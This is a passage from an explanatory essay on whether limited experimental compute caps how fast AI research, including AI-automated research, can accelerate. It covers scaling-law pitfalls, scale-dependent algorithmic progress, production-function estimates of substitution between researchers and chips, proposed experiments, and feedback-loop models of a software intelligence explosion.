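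The same laboratory gains less from reducing the chips each researcher needs than from reducing the chips each trial needs. If each researcher needs only half a chip, the laboratory can run 222 researchers and 222 trials, a gain of 11%. If each trial needs two chips instead of four, it can run 333 of each, a gain of two thirds. Even if researchers needed no chips, it could run no more than 250 trials a day, because trials already use four fifths of its chips. But if a trial needed only a quarter of a chip, researchers would use four fifths of the chips, and reducing their share would help more.

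Research also competes with customers for chips. Justin Lin of Alibaba's Qwen team complained that meeting daily demand already took up the vast majority of his team's compute and left little for long-term research, according to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*.

### When small runs mislead

Everything so far assumes that the results of small trials hold for large models, but in 2020 some very influential small trials led to a wrong conclusion. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had trained many small models to find out how developers should divide a growing compute budget between a bigger model and more text. Their results favoured bigger models. For a hundredfold increase in compute, their rule called for a model about 29 times larger but only about 3.5 times as much text.

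Two years later Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and training data should grow equally, by a factor of ten each in this example. Their rule is known as Chinchilla scaling, after the model they trained with it. Later researchers traced the error in the earlier rule to Kaplan's team using small models, leaving some parameters out of the count, and keeping the warm-up period (the opening phase in which the learning rate rises) the same length for every model. The two rules do almost equally well within the range that the team tested, so it was hard to detect the error from the small runs, but the difference grows with scale. Gundlach and colleagues calculated that a developer who followed the old rule with a large 2023 budget would have used 3.7 times more compute than necessary.

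Poor settings can mislead too. Gundlach and colleagues trained a small LSTM with dropout, which switches off random parts of a model during training, using the settings that earlier researchers had recommended. It reached a loss of 6.5, compared with 5.9 without dropout. By their fitted curves, the gap between the LSTM and the transformer at 10^16 operations is also about 0.6. One unsuitable setting could therefore have doubled the transformer's apparent advantage or wiped it out, depending on which model had it.

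Even a perfectly tuned small-scale comparison favors the worse design if the better one is ahead only at larger scale. If the two fitted curves held for very small models, which nobody in this study tested, they would cross at about 10^13 operations. Below that, the LSTM would look better, and a laboratory that ran only tiny trials would discard the transformer. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that some future ideas will also harm small models but help large ones. A laboratory can find these ideas only if it has enough computing power to run trials at several sizes.

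### Progress that depends on scale

This affects estimates of how fast AI software improves. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) compared hundreds of published models and estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance fell by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023, or roughly 2.5 per year. Many forecasts assume that such gains will continue and that developers of any size can achieve them.

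Gundlach and colleagues tried to find the individual inventions behind the factor of 22,000. In small models, the inventions they tested together gave a factor of 7.9. Including published estimates for inventions they could not test themselves, such as better data, raised the total to only about 76. They propose that a few inventions save much more compute in large models than in small ones. When they extended their curves to a large 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10^22 operations, the total came to 3,360. The move from LSTMs to transformers accounted for a factor of 352, Chinchilla scaling for 3.7, and all the inventions whose benefit does not depend on scale for only 2.6.

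A factor of 3,360 over eleven years is about 2.1 times a year. With a tiny computing budget of 10^16 operations, the estimated total could be as low as 20, or about 1.3 times a year. If these estimates are right, developers with large budgets saw fast progress largely because their budgets kept growing, while someone who trained small models throughout saw much less.

The evidence for the general pattern is stronger than the evidence for the exact numbers. The curves fit the small runs closely, but they are extrapolated so far that small errors in slope cause large errors in the result. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two slopes by 25% either way, holding the measured loss at 10^16 operations fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. They also studied only pretraining, and only inventions up to 2023, so their results do not cover the reinforcement learning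 that today's models depend on.

Ho and colleagues had looked for changes in slope and judged them negligible. But in historical data, newer algorithms and larger budgets arrive together, so their effects are hard to separate. Gundlach and colleagues ran a cleaner test by varying the budget while keeping the algorithm the same, although they could do this only with very small models.

The measured rate also depends on which design the models are compared with. One example is a series of ever larger transformers that all use mixture-of-experts, a design in which only part of the model works on each token. Their efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, only because the models get bigger, while their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of two. A developer can read the 63% as rapid software progress even if nobody has invented anything.

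Cunningham and colleagues accept that the usual way of measuring progress is wrong. It treats capability as the quality of the algorithms multiplied by training compute, or C = A · T, with C now standing for capability, A for algorithms and T for training compute. They offer an extreme alternative:

C = min(A, T) · T

Suppose training compute is 10 and the algorithms are at 5, so capability is 5 × 10 = 50. Raising the algorithms to 10 doubles capability to 100. Under the alternative formula, raising them further to 1,000 adds nothing, because min(1,000, 10) is still 10. The usual formula would give a capability of 10,000. If the alternative is right, even a brilliant team of AI researchers with no new chips would soon have algorithms that it could not use.

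They also give a reason to doubt that real research is like this. Perhaps developers found algorithms that work best at large scale because they were scaling up and had a strong reason to look for them. If the supply of chips stopped growing, AI researchers would have an equally strong reason to look for algorithms that work better at their current scale. The historical record can't show which explanation is right, because leading developers' budgets grew throughout.

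Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that the finding can support an argument for or against a software intelligence explosion, depending on one's other assumptions. It describes the finding as only weak evidence against using past progress to predict future progress. It considers the evidence moderate that attempts to limit algorithmic progress will fail if compute keeps growing, since larger budgets may bring efficiency gains without new inventions.

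Another possibility is that much of the measured progress came from better data rather than model design. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) compares improvements in models since GPT-2 with improvements in data over about the same period, when training text grew from about 9 billion tokens of web pages linked from Reddit to filtered versions of much of the internet. On what they call a naive interpretation of their result, most progress from 2019 to 2024 came from better data engineering. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also suggests that data quality may explain most software progress, and notes that earlier estimates mostly left out both data quality and scale dependence. Laboratories would still need chips to improve their data, because they usually test a new filter by training a model on the filtered text. The Olmo 3 logs show how many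 such trials a team may run.

### Learning more from each chip-hour

A laboratory that is short of chips can try to get more out of its experiments, most obviously by choosing them better. In the laboratory with 1,000 chips, one idea in ten worked. With perfect foresight, every trial would succeed and the laboratory would find ten times as many improvements, but choosing better could not raise the number further unless the ideas themselves improved. Researchers' actual foresight will be far from perfect, since they learn which ideas are promising mainly from earlier experiments. They may also have good reason to run a trial they expect to fail, if they would learn something about many other ideas from the failure.

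Stopping bad runs early can save almost as much compute. Suppose a laboratory trains each of 100 candidates for 5% of the full length and finishes only the best five. The short runs use as much compute as five full runs, and finishing the best five takes another 4.75, so the whole search uses about a tenth of the compute needed to finish all 100. The saving could never exceed a factor of 20, because every candidate has to get its first 5%. The laboratory will also discard any idea that starts slowly but would have pulled ahead later. Many training schedules make this problem worse by lowering the learning rate towards the end, which improves a model's loss late in the run. This makes it hard to compare two half-finished runs on different schedules.

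The Moshi project gives a rough idea of how much compute careful checking could save. Failed experiments took 10% of its compute and debugging runs took 3.9%. If these don't overlap, eliminating both would leave room for about 16% more of everything else. The true gain could be larger, since a hidden bug can spoil a result without anyone counting the run as a failure, and researchers might never retest a good idea that the bug made look useless.

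Better engineering can also reduce the time chips spend waiting. During Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, one group of chips generated long answers and another trained the model on them. The training chips were idle about 75% of the time because the answers came too slowly, even though Morrison and colleagues had already put a lot of work into reducing delays. One technique, which starts a new answer as soon as any other finishes, avoided an estimated 54% waste. Keeping the training chips fully busy would let them do at most four times as much, and only if other chips could generate answers fast enough.

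When it works, extrapolation saves more compute than any other method here. A series of small models can replace a large run as a test while using 1% of the compute. But the errors described above grow with the gap in size between the trials and the final model, and each intermediate run that would catch them needs more compute than the last. A laboratory that wants to be sure about a very large model therefore ends up training a fairly large one first.

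If researchers test ideas on models of a fixed ability, and better algorithms halve the compute needed to reach that ability, the same chips can run twice as many tests. This may be one of the better arguments against a compute bottleneck, because it gets stronger with each improvement, but it assumes that the test stays the same while the company's best models improve. If a reliable test needs 1% of the compute of the final run, and the company always uses its whole training budget for that run, better algorithms produce a better model but the test needs as much compute as before. Gundlach and colleagues' results also weaken the argument, because if most gains appear only at large scale, the compute needed for small experiments has fallen much more slowly than the compute needed for large ones.

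None of these methods removes a run's minimum time. Each update to a model's parameters starts from the result of the previous one, so updates must happen in order. A run of 50,000 updates at one second each takes about 14 hours. More chips can share the work of each update, but they must then exchange results before the next one starts. If this means each update takes at least 0.2 seconds, the run needs almost three hours, however many chips the laboratory uses. The laboratory could use more text per update and make fewer updates, but beyond a certain point the extra text barely improves each one.

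Reinforcement learning has a longer minimum running time because the model must write its answers before it can learn from them. Olmo 3's answers averaged more than 10,000 tokens and could reach 32,768. At 100 tokens a second, the longest would take about five and a half minutes to write. If each of 1,000 rounds had to wait for an answer that long, the run would take almost four days. Morrison and colleagues reduced the waiting by letting the model learn from finished answers while it was still writing others, so some answers came from a slightly outdated version of the model.

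Smaller models train faster, but their results are less reliable guides to how large models will behave. Suppose a laboratory tests an idea for twelve hours on small models, three days on a medium one and two weeks on a large one, moving to the next stage only if the idea works. An idea that passes every stage takes at least seventeen and a half days to test, however fast the researchers think. Skipping the medium model would save three days but increase the risk of spending two weeks on an idea that works only in small models.

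## How far extra thinking can replace experimental compute

If a laboratory gets more research labour but no more chips for experiments, how much it gains depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. At one extreme the extra thinking achieves nothing, and at the other the laboratory barely needs the chips. Economists measure where a case falls between these extremes with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). When σ is below 1, labour and chips are complements, so a shortage of one limits how much more of the other can help. When σ is above 1, they are substitutes, so plenty of one can make up for having very little of the other.

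### A formula with a ceiling

A production function is a formula that turns quantities of inputs into a quantity of output. Most of this debate uses the following one:

R = [αL^ρ + (1 − α)E^ρ]^(1/ρ)

R is research output, L is research labour and E is experimental compute, each measured as a multiple of its present level. The weight α measures how much labour matters initially. With α = 0.5, 1% more of either labour or compute initially raises output by about 0.5%. The exponent ρ (rho) determines how quickly extra labour loses its value as compute becomes the scarce input. It sets the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1 / (1 − ρ).

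Now hold E at 1 and let L grow. If ρ is −0.5, then L^ρ is 1 divided by the square root of L, which is 0.1 for a hundred times the labour and 0.01 for ten thousand times. As L grows without limit, the labour term shrinks to nothing and only the compute term remains:

R → (1 − α)^(1/ρ)

With α = 0.5 and ρ = −0.5, the maximum speed-up is 0.5^(−2), or 4, so even an unlimited supply of perfect researchers would make research only four times as fast as today. The table gives the speed-up for other values of ρ, with α = 0.5 and compute fixed.

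| ρ | σ | 2× labour | 10× labour | 1,000× labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.33 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 1.37 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 1.40 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.41 | 3.2 | 32 | no ceiling |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.46 | 4.3 | 266 | no ceiling |

The row for ρ = −1 is Amdahl's law, which gives the speed-up of a job when only part of it gets faster. At that value the formula becomes R = 1 / (α/L + (1 − α)/E), and setting E to 1 and writing p for α and s for L gives the law's usual equation. The law therefore describes a laboratory where σ is 0.5, and anyone who argues that researchers would reorganise their work around the slow part is in effect arguing that σ is higher.

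The formula divides by zero at ρ = 0, but as ρ approaches 0 it approaches L^α × E^(1−α), which economists call the Cobb–Douglas function. Extra labour then always speeds up research, but less than proportionally. When ρ is above 0, labour can replace experiments so easily that research can continue without them. At ρ = 0.5, a laboratory with no experimental chips could maintain today's pace with four times as much labour.

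The weight α gets less attention than ρ but can matter as much. If a company divides its budget sensibly, each input's share of spending should equal its weight. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) use OpenAI's 2024 budget of $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute, which puts compute's share at 59%. Counting only research staff, adding their equity and using a broader measure of research spending raises that share to about 75%, and Ho and Whitfill settle on two thirds. With that weight on compute, the ceiling for ρ = −0.2 falls from 32 to less than 8.

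People who agree that there is no ceiling can still disagree widely about how much extra labour would speed up research, because the答案 depends on this weight. In a Cobb–Douglas model with fixed compute, a hundred times the labour makes research 4.6 times faster if labour's weight is one third, and 12.6 times faster with the 0.55 in Tadepalli's formula. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which considers technology in general, uses a weight of 0.7, based on labour's share of research spending across the American economy. With that weight, research would be 25 times faster. The weight for AI research is probably nearer the bottom of this range, since AI companies spend an unusually large share of their research budgets on equipment.

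### From washing machines to AI research

In a 2025 Forethought note on compute bottlenecks, Tom Davidson sets out the case that compute puts a low ceiling on how much AI research can accelerate, then argues against it. He begins with an imagined exchange in which a sceptic says that ideas have to be tested on chips. An advocate replies that research could still settle at a very fast pace once every experiment is as good as possible. The sceptic answers that this pace would not last, because each new idea takes more experiments to find than the one before, so a fixed stock of chips will yield slower and slower progress.

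Davidson then gives what he calls the economist's version, which researchers at Epoch AI had put forward. They took their estimate of σ from Oberfield and Raval's study of American manufacturing, which found an elasticity of about 0.7 between labour and capital. That corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. If AI research works the same way and α is 0.5, the ceiling is a little under 6. Davidson was told that estimates of ρ from across the economy run from about −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the ceiling between 2 and 100.

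He gives many reasons to distrust this calculation. Some concern the estimates, which are hard to make and depend on messy data. These problems make the ceiling less certain, but the true ceiling could as easily be lower as higher.

His point about extrapolation is a stronger objection. The studies typically look at cases where the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. In the table above, doubling labour makes research 1.33 times as fast if the ceiling is 2 and 1.41 times as fast if there is no ceiling. Economists would have to measure output to within a few per cent to tell these cases apart, and even then the same formula might not hold for changes a thousand times larger. However, this objection only removes one argument for a low ceiling and doesn't provide evidence for a high one.

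Davidson also argues that firms can reorganise. Studies of effects over a year or so find strong bottlenecks, but over the long run economies behave more as if ρ were 0. He explains the difference with a hypothesis from the economist Chad Jones. A factory that suddenly gets twice as many workers has too few machines, but over the years people invent methods that suit the new mix. AI researchers who think very fast might invent such methods in days or weeks. In the extreme, they could do the arithmetic of a training run in their heads, so labour can in principle replace compute entirely.

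Finding better ways to do research can itself require compute. For example, a team that wants to rely on much smaller trials first has to train some large models to check that the small ones are a good guide. An AI system doing research can't save compute by working through calculations in words either, because its reasoning also runs on chips, and multiplying two numbers this way takes far more operations than multiplying them directly. Reorganising research would still raise the limit on how fast it can progress, but some of that reorganisation would have to wait for the same scarce chips.

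### Smarter researchers and better trials

AI researchers could become smarter and faster as well as more numerous. Davidson thinks estimates from manufacturing provide no evidence about the effect of this, because factories that hire more workers mostly hire people much like the ones they already have. He cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI would progress if all of a company's researchers were as good as its best one rather than its median one. Their median guess was six times.

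If they are right, replacing researchers with the most able people who already exist would gain as much as the manufacturing estimate allows for an infinite number of researchers. The two figures have different starting points, since a real company already employs some of its best people and would gain less from the change. Eight guesses are not much evidence, but they suggest that people in the field don't think they are close to a ceiling of six.

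The formula has no separate term for intelligence. If a brilliant researcher is simply worth a thousand ordinary ones, L goes up by a thousand and the ceiling doesn't change. Intelligence raises the ceiling only if it does something that adding researchers can't, such as getting twice as much information out of each run, which has the same effect as doubling E and so doubles the ceiling. The main question is therefore how much more a superhuman researcher could learn from each run.

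Davidson also argues that better algorithms let the same chips run more experiments, which he thinks undermines the sceptic's argument. The sceptic can answer that only near-frontier experiments count, meaning those whose size is a fixed fraction, perhaps 1%, of the largest training run, and that better algorithms do not increase the number of these.

Davidson replies that if near-frontier experiments were the true bottleneck, progress should have slowed over the past ten years, and it did not. The largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of such experiments the world could run has fallen. A reader of Forethought's note objected that one company's experience could differ from the world's. A company that goes from spending $1 million on a model to spending $100 million can still spend half the model's cost on 500 trials, each a thousandth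 of full size. Davidson suspected that companies had let their largest runs grow faster than their trials, but said he was not confident of it.

Davidson also doubts the ceilings that the economic estimates imply. He finds a maximum of 10 implausible and a maximum of 30 somewhat implausible, given how much unlimited talent could improve a laboratory's code, ideas and experimental designs. An AI laboratory can run smaller experiments, but a washing-machine factory has no equivalent option, so estimates from factories may well overstate the bottleneck in AI. However, which ceilings are plausible is the question in dispute, and Davidson concedes that a sceptic could simply accept a low maximum.

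The last argument on his list disputes the formula's assumption that the scarcest input limits research progress. There may be several separate routes to better AI, such as better training data, better experimental design and better software built around existing models, and a laboratory needs only one that requires little compute. This argument is strong if such a route exists, but the largest past gains don't suggest one. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, the most important algorithmic advances took a great deal of compute to develop and validate, and better training data has to be tested on chips too.

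Davidson concludes that ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0, so the ceiling is at least about 30. He puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion, which he defines as a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) in under a year without more hardware, at 10% to 40%. He also says that the value of ρ within his range makes little difference until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. That seems to understate its effect. With a thousand times the labour, research goes 32 times faster if ρ is 0 but only 10 times faster if it is −0.2. That reduction of about two thirds would be noticeable, even if progress remained very fast by present standards.

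### What past growth says about the formula

In the discussion under Forethought's note, one commenter went further than Davidson and criticized the formula itself. The commenter imagined a world with today's chips where Bob, an average company employee whose thinking is slowed tenfold, does all the AI research. An economist there could use ρ = −0.4 to argue that billions of superintelligent researchers would get only a few times as much done as Bob, yet real companies already do far better than that. The formula is symmetrical, so an economist in a world whose only computer is a man with an abacus could also use it to argue that modern chips would barely speed anything up.

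Davidson answered that the calculation works only if both inputs are useful at the start. In Bob's world nobody would pay for another chip, because Bob can't use the ones he has, and α would be far from 0.5. In the real world companies pay very high salaries for good researchers, and those researchers keep asking for more compute. He takes this as a sign that neither input has yet become a hard limit. Another commenter doubted the evidence from pay, suggesting that companies hire famous researchers partly to attract investors.

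The same critic had a stronger argument from history. He estimated that the compute available for AI experiments grew by about eight orders of magnitude (a factor of 100 million) over 13 years, while the labour devoted to frontier research grew by three or four. If the two inputs were strong complements, growth this uneven should have made one of them a severe bottleneck at the start or end of the period.

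If labour and compute matter equally today and ρ is −0.4, the formula gives labour a weight of only about 1% at the time when there was a thousandth of the labour and a hundred-millionth of the compute. That would mean doubling the number of researchers then would have made almost no difference to progress, which few people who remember those years would accept. The formula also implies that the share of company budgets spent on chips should have fallen as chips got cheaper, and it plainly hasn't.

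Davidson found this a convincing objection to the simple formula, but thought a version that replaces compute with the number of near-frontier experiments would withstand it. If a laboratory has total compute C and its largest training run takes F, it can run 100 × C / F experiments at 1% of full size. C and F have both grown enormously, so the number of experiments has changed far less than C. This version also explains why companies keep spending more on chips, since they need more each year just to run the same number of near-frontier experiments.

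The near-frontier version suggests that extra compute would be worthless to a company with OpenAI's chips and a staff of aliens who think ten times more slowly than people, since they couldn't write code fast enough to use the chips they already had. Davidson doubts this, because the aliens could let the chips search automatically through thousands of model designs, much as evolution produced brains without any researchers. He calls the case probably the best argument against the near-frontier version, but not a decisive one.

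### Estimates from four laboratories

Parker Whitfill pointed out in the same discussion that one can't tell whether two inputs are substitutes from quantities alone. Wages rose over the period and the price of computation fell sharply, so companies would have bought more compute per researcher almost regardless of how easily one can replace the other. Substitutability shows in how strongly they responded to the change in prices, which Whitfill and Wu tried to measure at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

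Their method rests on the assumption that a company buys whatever mix of researchers and chips gets its research done most cheaply. The production function then implies a simple relationship:

ln(E / L) = σ × ln(w / r) + constant

Here E and L are the actual quantities of research compute and staff, w is the wage and r is the price of a unit of compute. Suppose wages double and the price of compute falls to a fifth of its old level, so that researchers become ten times as expensive relative to compute. A company would then multiply its compute per researcher by about 3 if σ is 0.5, by 10 if σ is 1, and by 100 if σ is 2. When σ is 1, the division of its budget between compute and staff stays the same. The slope of a line through the companies' data is therefore an estimate of σ when compute per researcher is plotted against w/r on logarithmic scales.

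Using raw compute, the estimated slope is 2.58. Its standard error, a measure of how far the estimate might be off by chance, is 0.34, or 0.66 after allowing for uncertainty in the data. A slope this high would mean that thinking can replace experiments very easily. With equal weights on labour and compute, a hundred times the labour and no extra compute would make research about 35 times faster.

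Whitfill and Wu then tried a version that counts near-frontier experiments instead. They divided research compute by training compute, T, to get the number of full-size trials a company could run, and allowed for the possibility that much smaller trials give the same information. The relationship gains one term:

ln(E / L) = σ × ln(w / r) + (1 − σ) × ln T + constant

This time the estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, labour and near-frontier experiments are perfect complements, so more researchers without more experiments would add nothing.

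The reversal comes from the rising price of near-frontier experiments. In the same example, wages double and computation falls to a fifth of its price. If the largest training runs also grow a thousandfold, a trial at 1% of full size needs a thousand times as many operations at a fifth of the price each, so it costs 200 times as much. Relative to a researcher's wage, computation has become ten times cheaper, but a near-frontier trial has become a hundred times more expensive. If thinking could easily replace trials, companies should have cut back on trials and hired far more people. Instead, they kept devoting more of their budgets to compute. This looks like substitution if we use the price of computation, but like complementarity if we use the price of a near-frontier trial.

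Both estimates are hard to believe if taken literally. With equal weights, a σ of 2.58 means that a laboratory could stop all its experiments and keep up its pace with about three times as many researchers. That is hard to reconcile with how poorly theory predicts the effect of a change to a large model. A σ of zero means that companies were paying very high salaries to people whose extra work achieved nothing. The true value is probably between the two, but the study doesn't show where.

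Much of the problem is the data. Companies do not publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was one third of training compute for every company and year, based on one press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. A different but constant ratio would not affect σ, but if the ratio drifted over time, both estimates could be wrong. Drift is likely, since the Olmo developers' split between development and final training changed considerably between projects.

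Assuming that research compute is always a third of training compute particularly weakens the near-frontier version. It fixes the number of full-size trials, so one of the two inputs never changes in the data, as Whitfill and Wu acknowledge. The second equation explains 98% of the variation, but some of that close fit arises because the assumption puts training compute on both sides of the equation.

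The other figures are rough too. The headcounts include people who do no research. The wages come from company accounts for DeepMind up to 2023 and for OpenAI's years as a nonprofit, and otherwise from job advertisements, salary websites and similar sources. The compute prices are estimates based on guesses about which chips each company was using. The panel has only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

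Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis in several ways to see how much these problems mattered:

| Data or method | σ, raw compute | σ, near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to correct for bias | 2.77 | 0.13 |

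They describe the results as qualitatively similar in all cases, which is true of near-frontier experiments, where every estimate of σ is close to zero or below it, but less true of raw compute. Calculating the price of compute differently moves σ for raw compute from 2.58 to 0.89, from strong substitutes to mild complements. With equal weights, the lower value would put the ceiling at about 325, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a σ of 1, which would mean no ceiling. The estimate for the years since 2020, which are the most relevant to today's laboratories, is also too uncertain to exclude 1.

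One statistical result favours the near-frontier version. If raw compute were the right input to count, adding training compute to the equation should not have changed the estimate of σ, but the estimate changed completely. However, the raw-compute version has better data, and both versions could be wrong. Both also treat all researchers as equally good and assume that AI did no research labour before 2025, so they measure how companies substituted between human staff and chips. An AI researcher faster or more capable than any person might replace experiments at a different rate.

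A year later, Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, called these findings "inconclusive". Besides the quality of the data, they point to the problem that nobody knows whether the need for experimental compute grows with the size of the final training run, which depends on how far results from small models carry over to large ones. Later models of AI progress have not resolved this question. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats tasks within AI research as complements but leaves experimental compute to future work, though it says that compute could be a strong complement to labour.

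### A trial with random budgets

Company records can't separate the effect of more researchers from everything else that changed in the same years, but an experiment could. Ho and Whitfill propose randomly assigning compute budgets to researchers and measuring how much innovation each budget produces. Cunningham and colleagues would give some teams extra labour, some extra compute and some both.

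Suppose each team has a month to reduce the compute needed to train a small model to a fixed level of quality. Some teams work with one AI researcher and others with a hundred, but all have the same chips for trials. If labour and compute start with equal weights, the larger teams should progress about twice as fast if ρ is −1, six times as fast if it is −0.2 and ten times as fast if it is 0. Even a noisy experiment could distinguish these outcomes. If the larger teams had only two AI researchers, the predictions would differ by a few per cent and be hard to tell apart.

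That gives AI labour an advantage over human labour in such a trial. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labour mainly because it is cheaper, since a company is unlikely to assign a hundred extra researchers to a randomly chosen team. The company can vary AI labour a hundredfold by running more copies, as long as it counts the chips that run them separately from the chips that run the trials.

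The teams that get more of both inputs test for a different problem. The production function assumes that doubling labour and compute together doubles research output. Trammell (2026) explains in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that this may fail because a second team adds almost nothing by repeating the first team's discovery, whereas a factory with twice the inputs can make twice as many of the same goods. If a hundred AI researchers achieve little with a fixed number of chips, they may be short of compute or duplicating each other's work. If they still achieve little with a hundred times the chips, duplication is the more likely explanation.

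A trial on small models would not show whether the same progress takes more experimental compute as models grow, which is the question that separates Whitfill and Wu's two estimates. The laboratory would have to repeat the trial with larger models, and then check whether improvements found in small models also work in large ones. Ho and Whitfill also recommend such scaling tests, but admit that testing an idea at the frontier takes enough compute for a frontier training run, which only a few companies have, and that the results might still be used in a flawed model. A commenter on *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* doubted that the trials were feasible or would add much to existing machine-learning research, and preferred to study what stops AI from doing particular research tasks. That would show when AI can supply the labour, but not how much progress the labour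 would bring with the same chips.

Cunningham and colleagues also suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with twice of both. This would be an inexpensive and useful check on the weight α, because a manager who expects much more progress from doubling compute than from doubling researchers implies that compute has the larger weight. The answers would not show whether the maximum speed-up is low or high. A manager who answered 1.33 to each of the first two questions would imply a maximum speed-up of 2, while one who answered 1.41 would imply no maximum, and nobody can judge a hypothetical reorganisation that precisely. Asking about a hundredfold increase in researchers would separate the cases better, but managers have no experience of such an increase.

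In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still listed all these proposals as data they would like companies to gather. Existing surveys measure something else. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked 349 technical workers, including 71 researchers, how much more value they were creating with AI tools. The answers came to between 1.4 and 2 times, but researchers may have used more experimental compute to create the extra value, so the figures don't provide an estimate of σ.

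The interviews in Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* come closest to the missing survey. AI researchers were asked to recall a substantial project of their own that had lasted at least a month, and to imagine doing it at a company staffed by AI copies that work 30 times faster than people. The company has enough extra chips to run the copies, but only its normal compute for everything else. In the formula, this multiplies L many times over and leaves E unchanged. The limitation is that the project was already finished, and its experiments had been planned by people with little labour and a certain number of chips. With abundant labour, they might have planned different experiments. An interviewee who imagines speeding up only the original plan will give an answer close to Amdahl's law, whatever the true value of σ.

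## Whether AI could keep accelerating its own development on a fixed stock of chips

Suppose AI researchers make progress several times faster without new chips, and the better AI they produce joins the research. The result could be a one-time speed-up, in which progress moves to a faster pace and then holds it or slows down. It could be a growth spurt, in which progress keeps getting faster, but only for a while. Or it could be self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps getting faster with no growth in outside inputs.

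Fully automating research adds a lot of labour, so it should bring at least the one-time speed-up. But research may not keep accelerating, because improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, illustrate this with a toy model. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can then run two researchers. The table shows their two versions of this model, with one row added.

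| Efficiency doubling | Researchers at work | Papers needed, if the number triples | Months | Papers needed, if it grows by half | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| Fourth | 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

Both laboratories are fully automated, and in both each improvement takes more work than the last. In one, the work triples each time, so the growing workforce can't keep up and progress peters out. In the other, the work grows by only half each time, so each doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before. If that continued forever, infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months, so some real limit would stop it first.

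Eth and Davidson use r for the number of times software doubles when cumulative research doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. When r is 1, each software doubling takes twice as much work as the one before. Progress can still be fast while it is slowing. If the first doubling after full automation takes a month and r is 0.7, software improves about 30-fold in just under a year, which they consider roughly comparable to today's yearly gains from software and hardware together. If the first doubling takes the same 30 days but r is 3, the next three take 19 days, 12 days and under 8 days.

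Ord describes a neglected class of growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity in a finite time.

Cunningham and colleagues consider growth spurts very likely, because AI will help with some parts of model training more than others. Suppose two processes each use half of the compute in a training run, and AI can improve only one of them. Cutting that process's compute to a tenth would reduce the run's total compute by a factor of 1.8, and reducing it to zero would only halve the total. Improvements can also reach a natural limit. If a program uses half of a chip's capacity, its efficiency on that chip can at most double.

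### The loop as a product of three numbers

Better algorithms make AI more able, more able AI adds to research effort, and research effort produces better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues give each link an elasticity, the percentage change in its output when its input rises by 1%. Acceleration sustains itself if

return to research × response of research effort to ability × response of ability to algorithms > 1

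If a 1% improvement in algorithms feeds back into research and leads to a further improvement of more than 1%, progress speeds up. The return to research is the benefit of 1% more research effort divided by the rate at which each improvement makes the next one harder, so it already accounts for ideas getting harder to find.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the return to research by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, counting both staff and chips. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the estimated return is ln 3 / ln 3, or 1.

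They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score per model. The score rises by about 4.5 points when training compute doubles, and they assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect. This gives a response of 6.5 in the units of their formula.

The remaining number, x, is the response of research effort to ability. Nobody has measured it properly, so Cunningham and colleagues work out how large it would have to be:

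1 × x × 6.5 > 1, so x > 0.15

For Anthropic to reach the threshold, each extra ECI point would have to raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would reach it if switching to the newer model made its research about 15% more productive.

For a rough comparison, they use the 16-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Studies of the earlier period had not clearly shown any benefit from AI on engineering work. Anthropic staff using Claude Mythos Preview later reported a fourfold gain in productivity. A fourfold gain spread over 16 points is about 9% per point, and 1 × 0.09 × 6.5 is just under 0.6. At that value, doubling algorithmic efficiency would raise research effort by about half, but keeping up the pace would require twice the effort. Progress would slow unless people or chips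 were added from outside.

### How firm the calibration is

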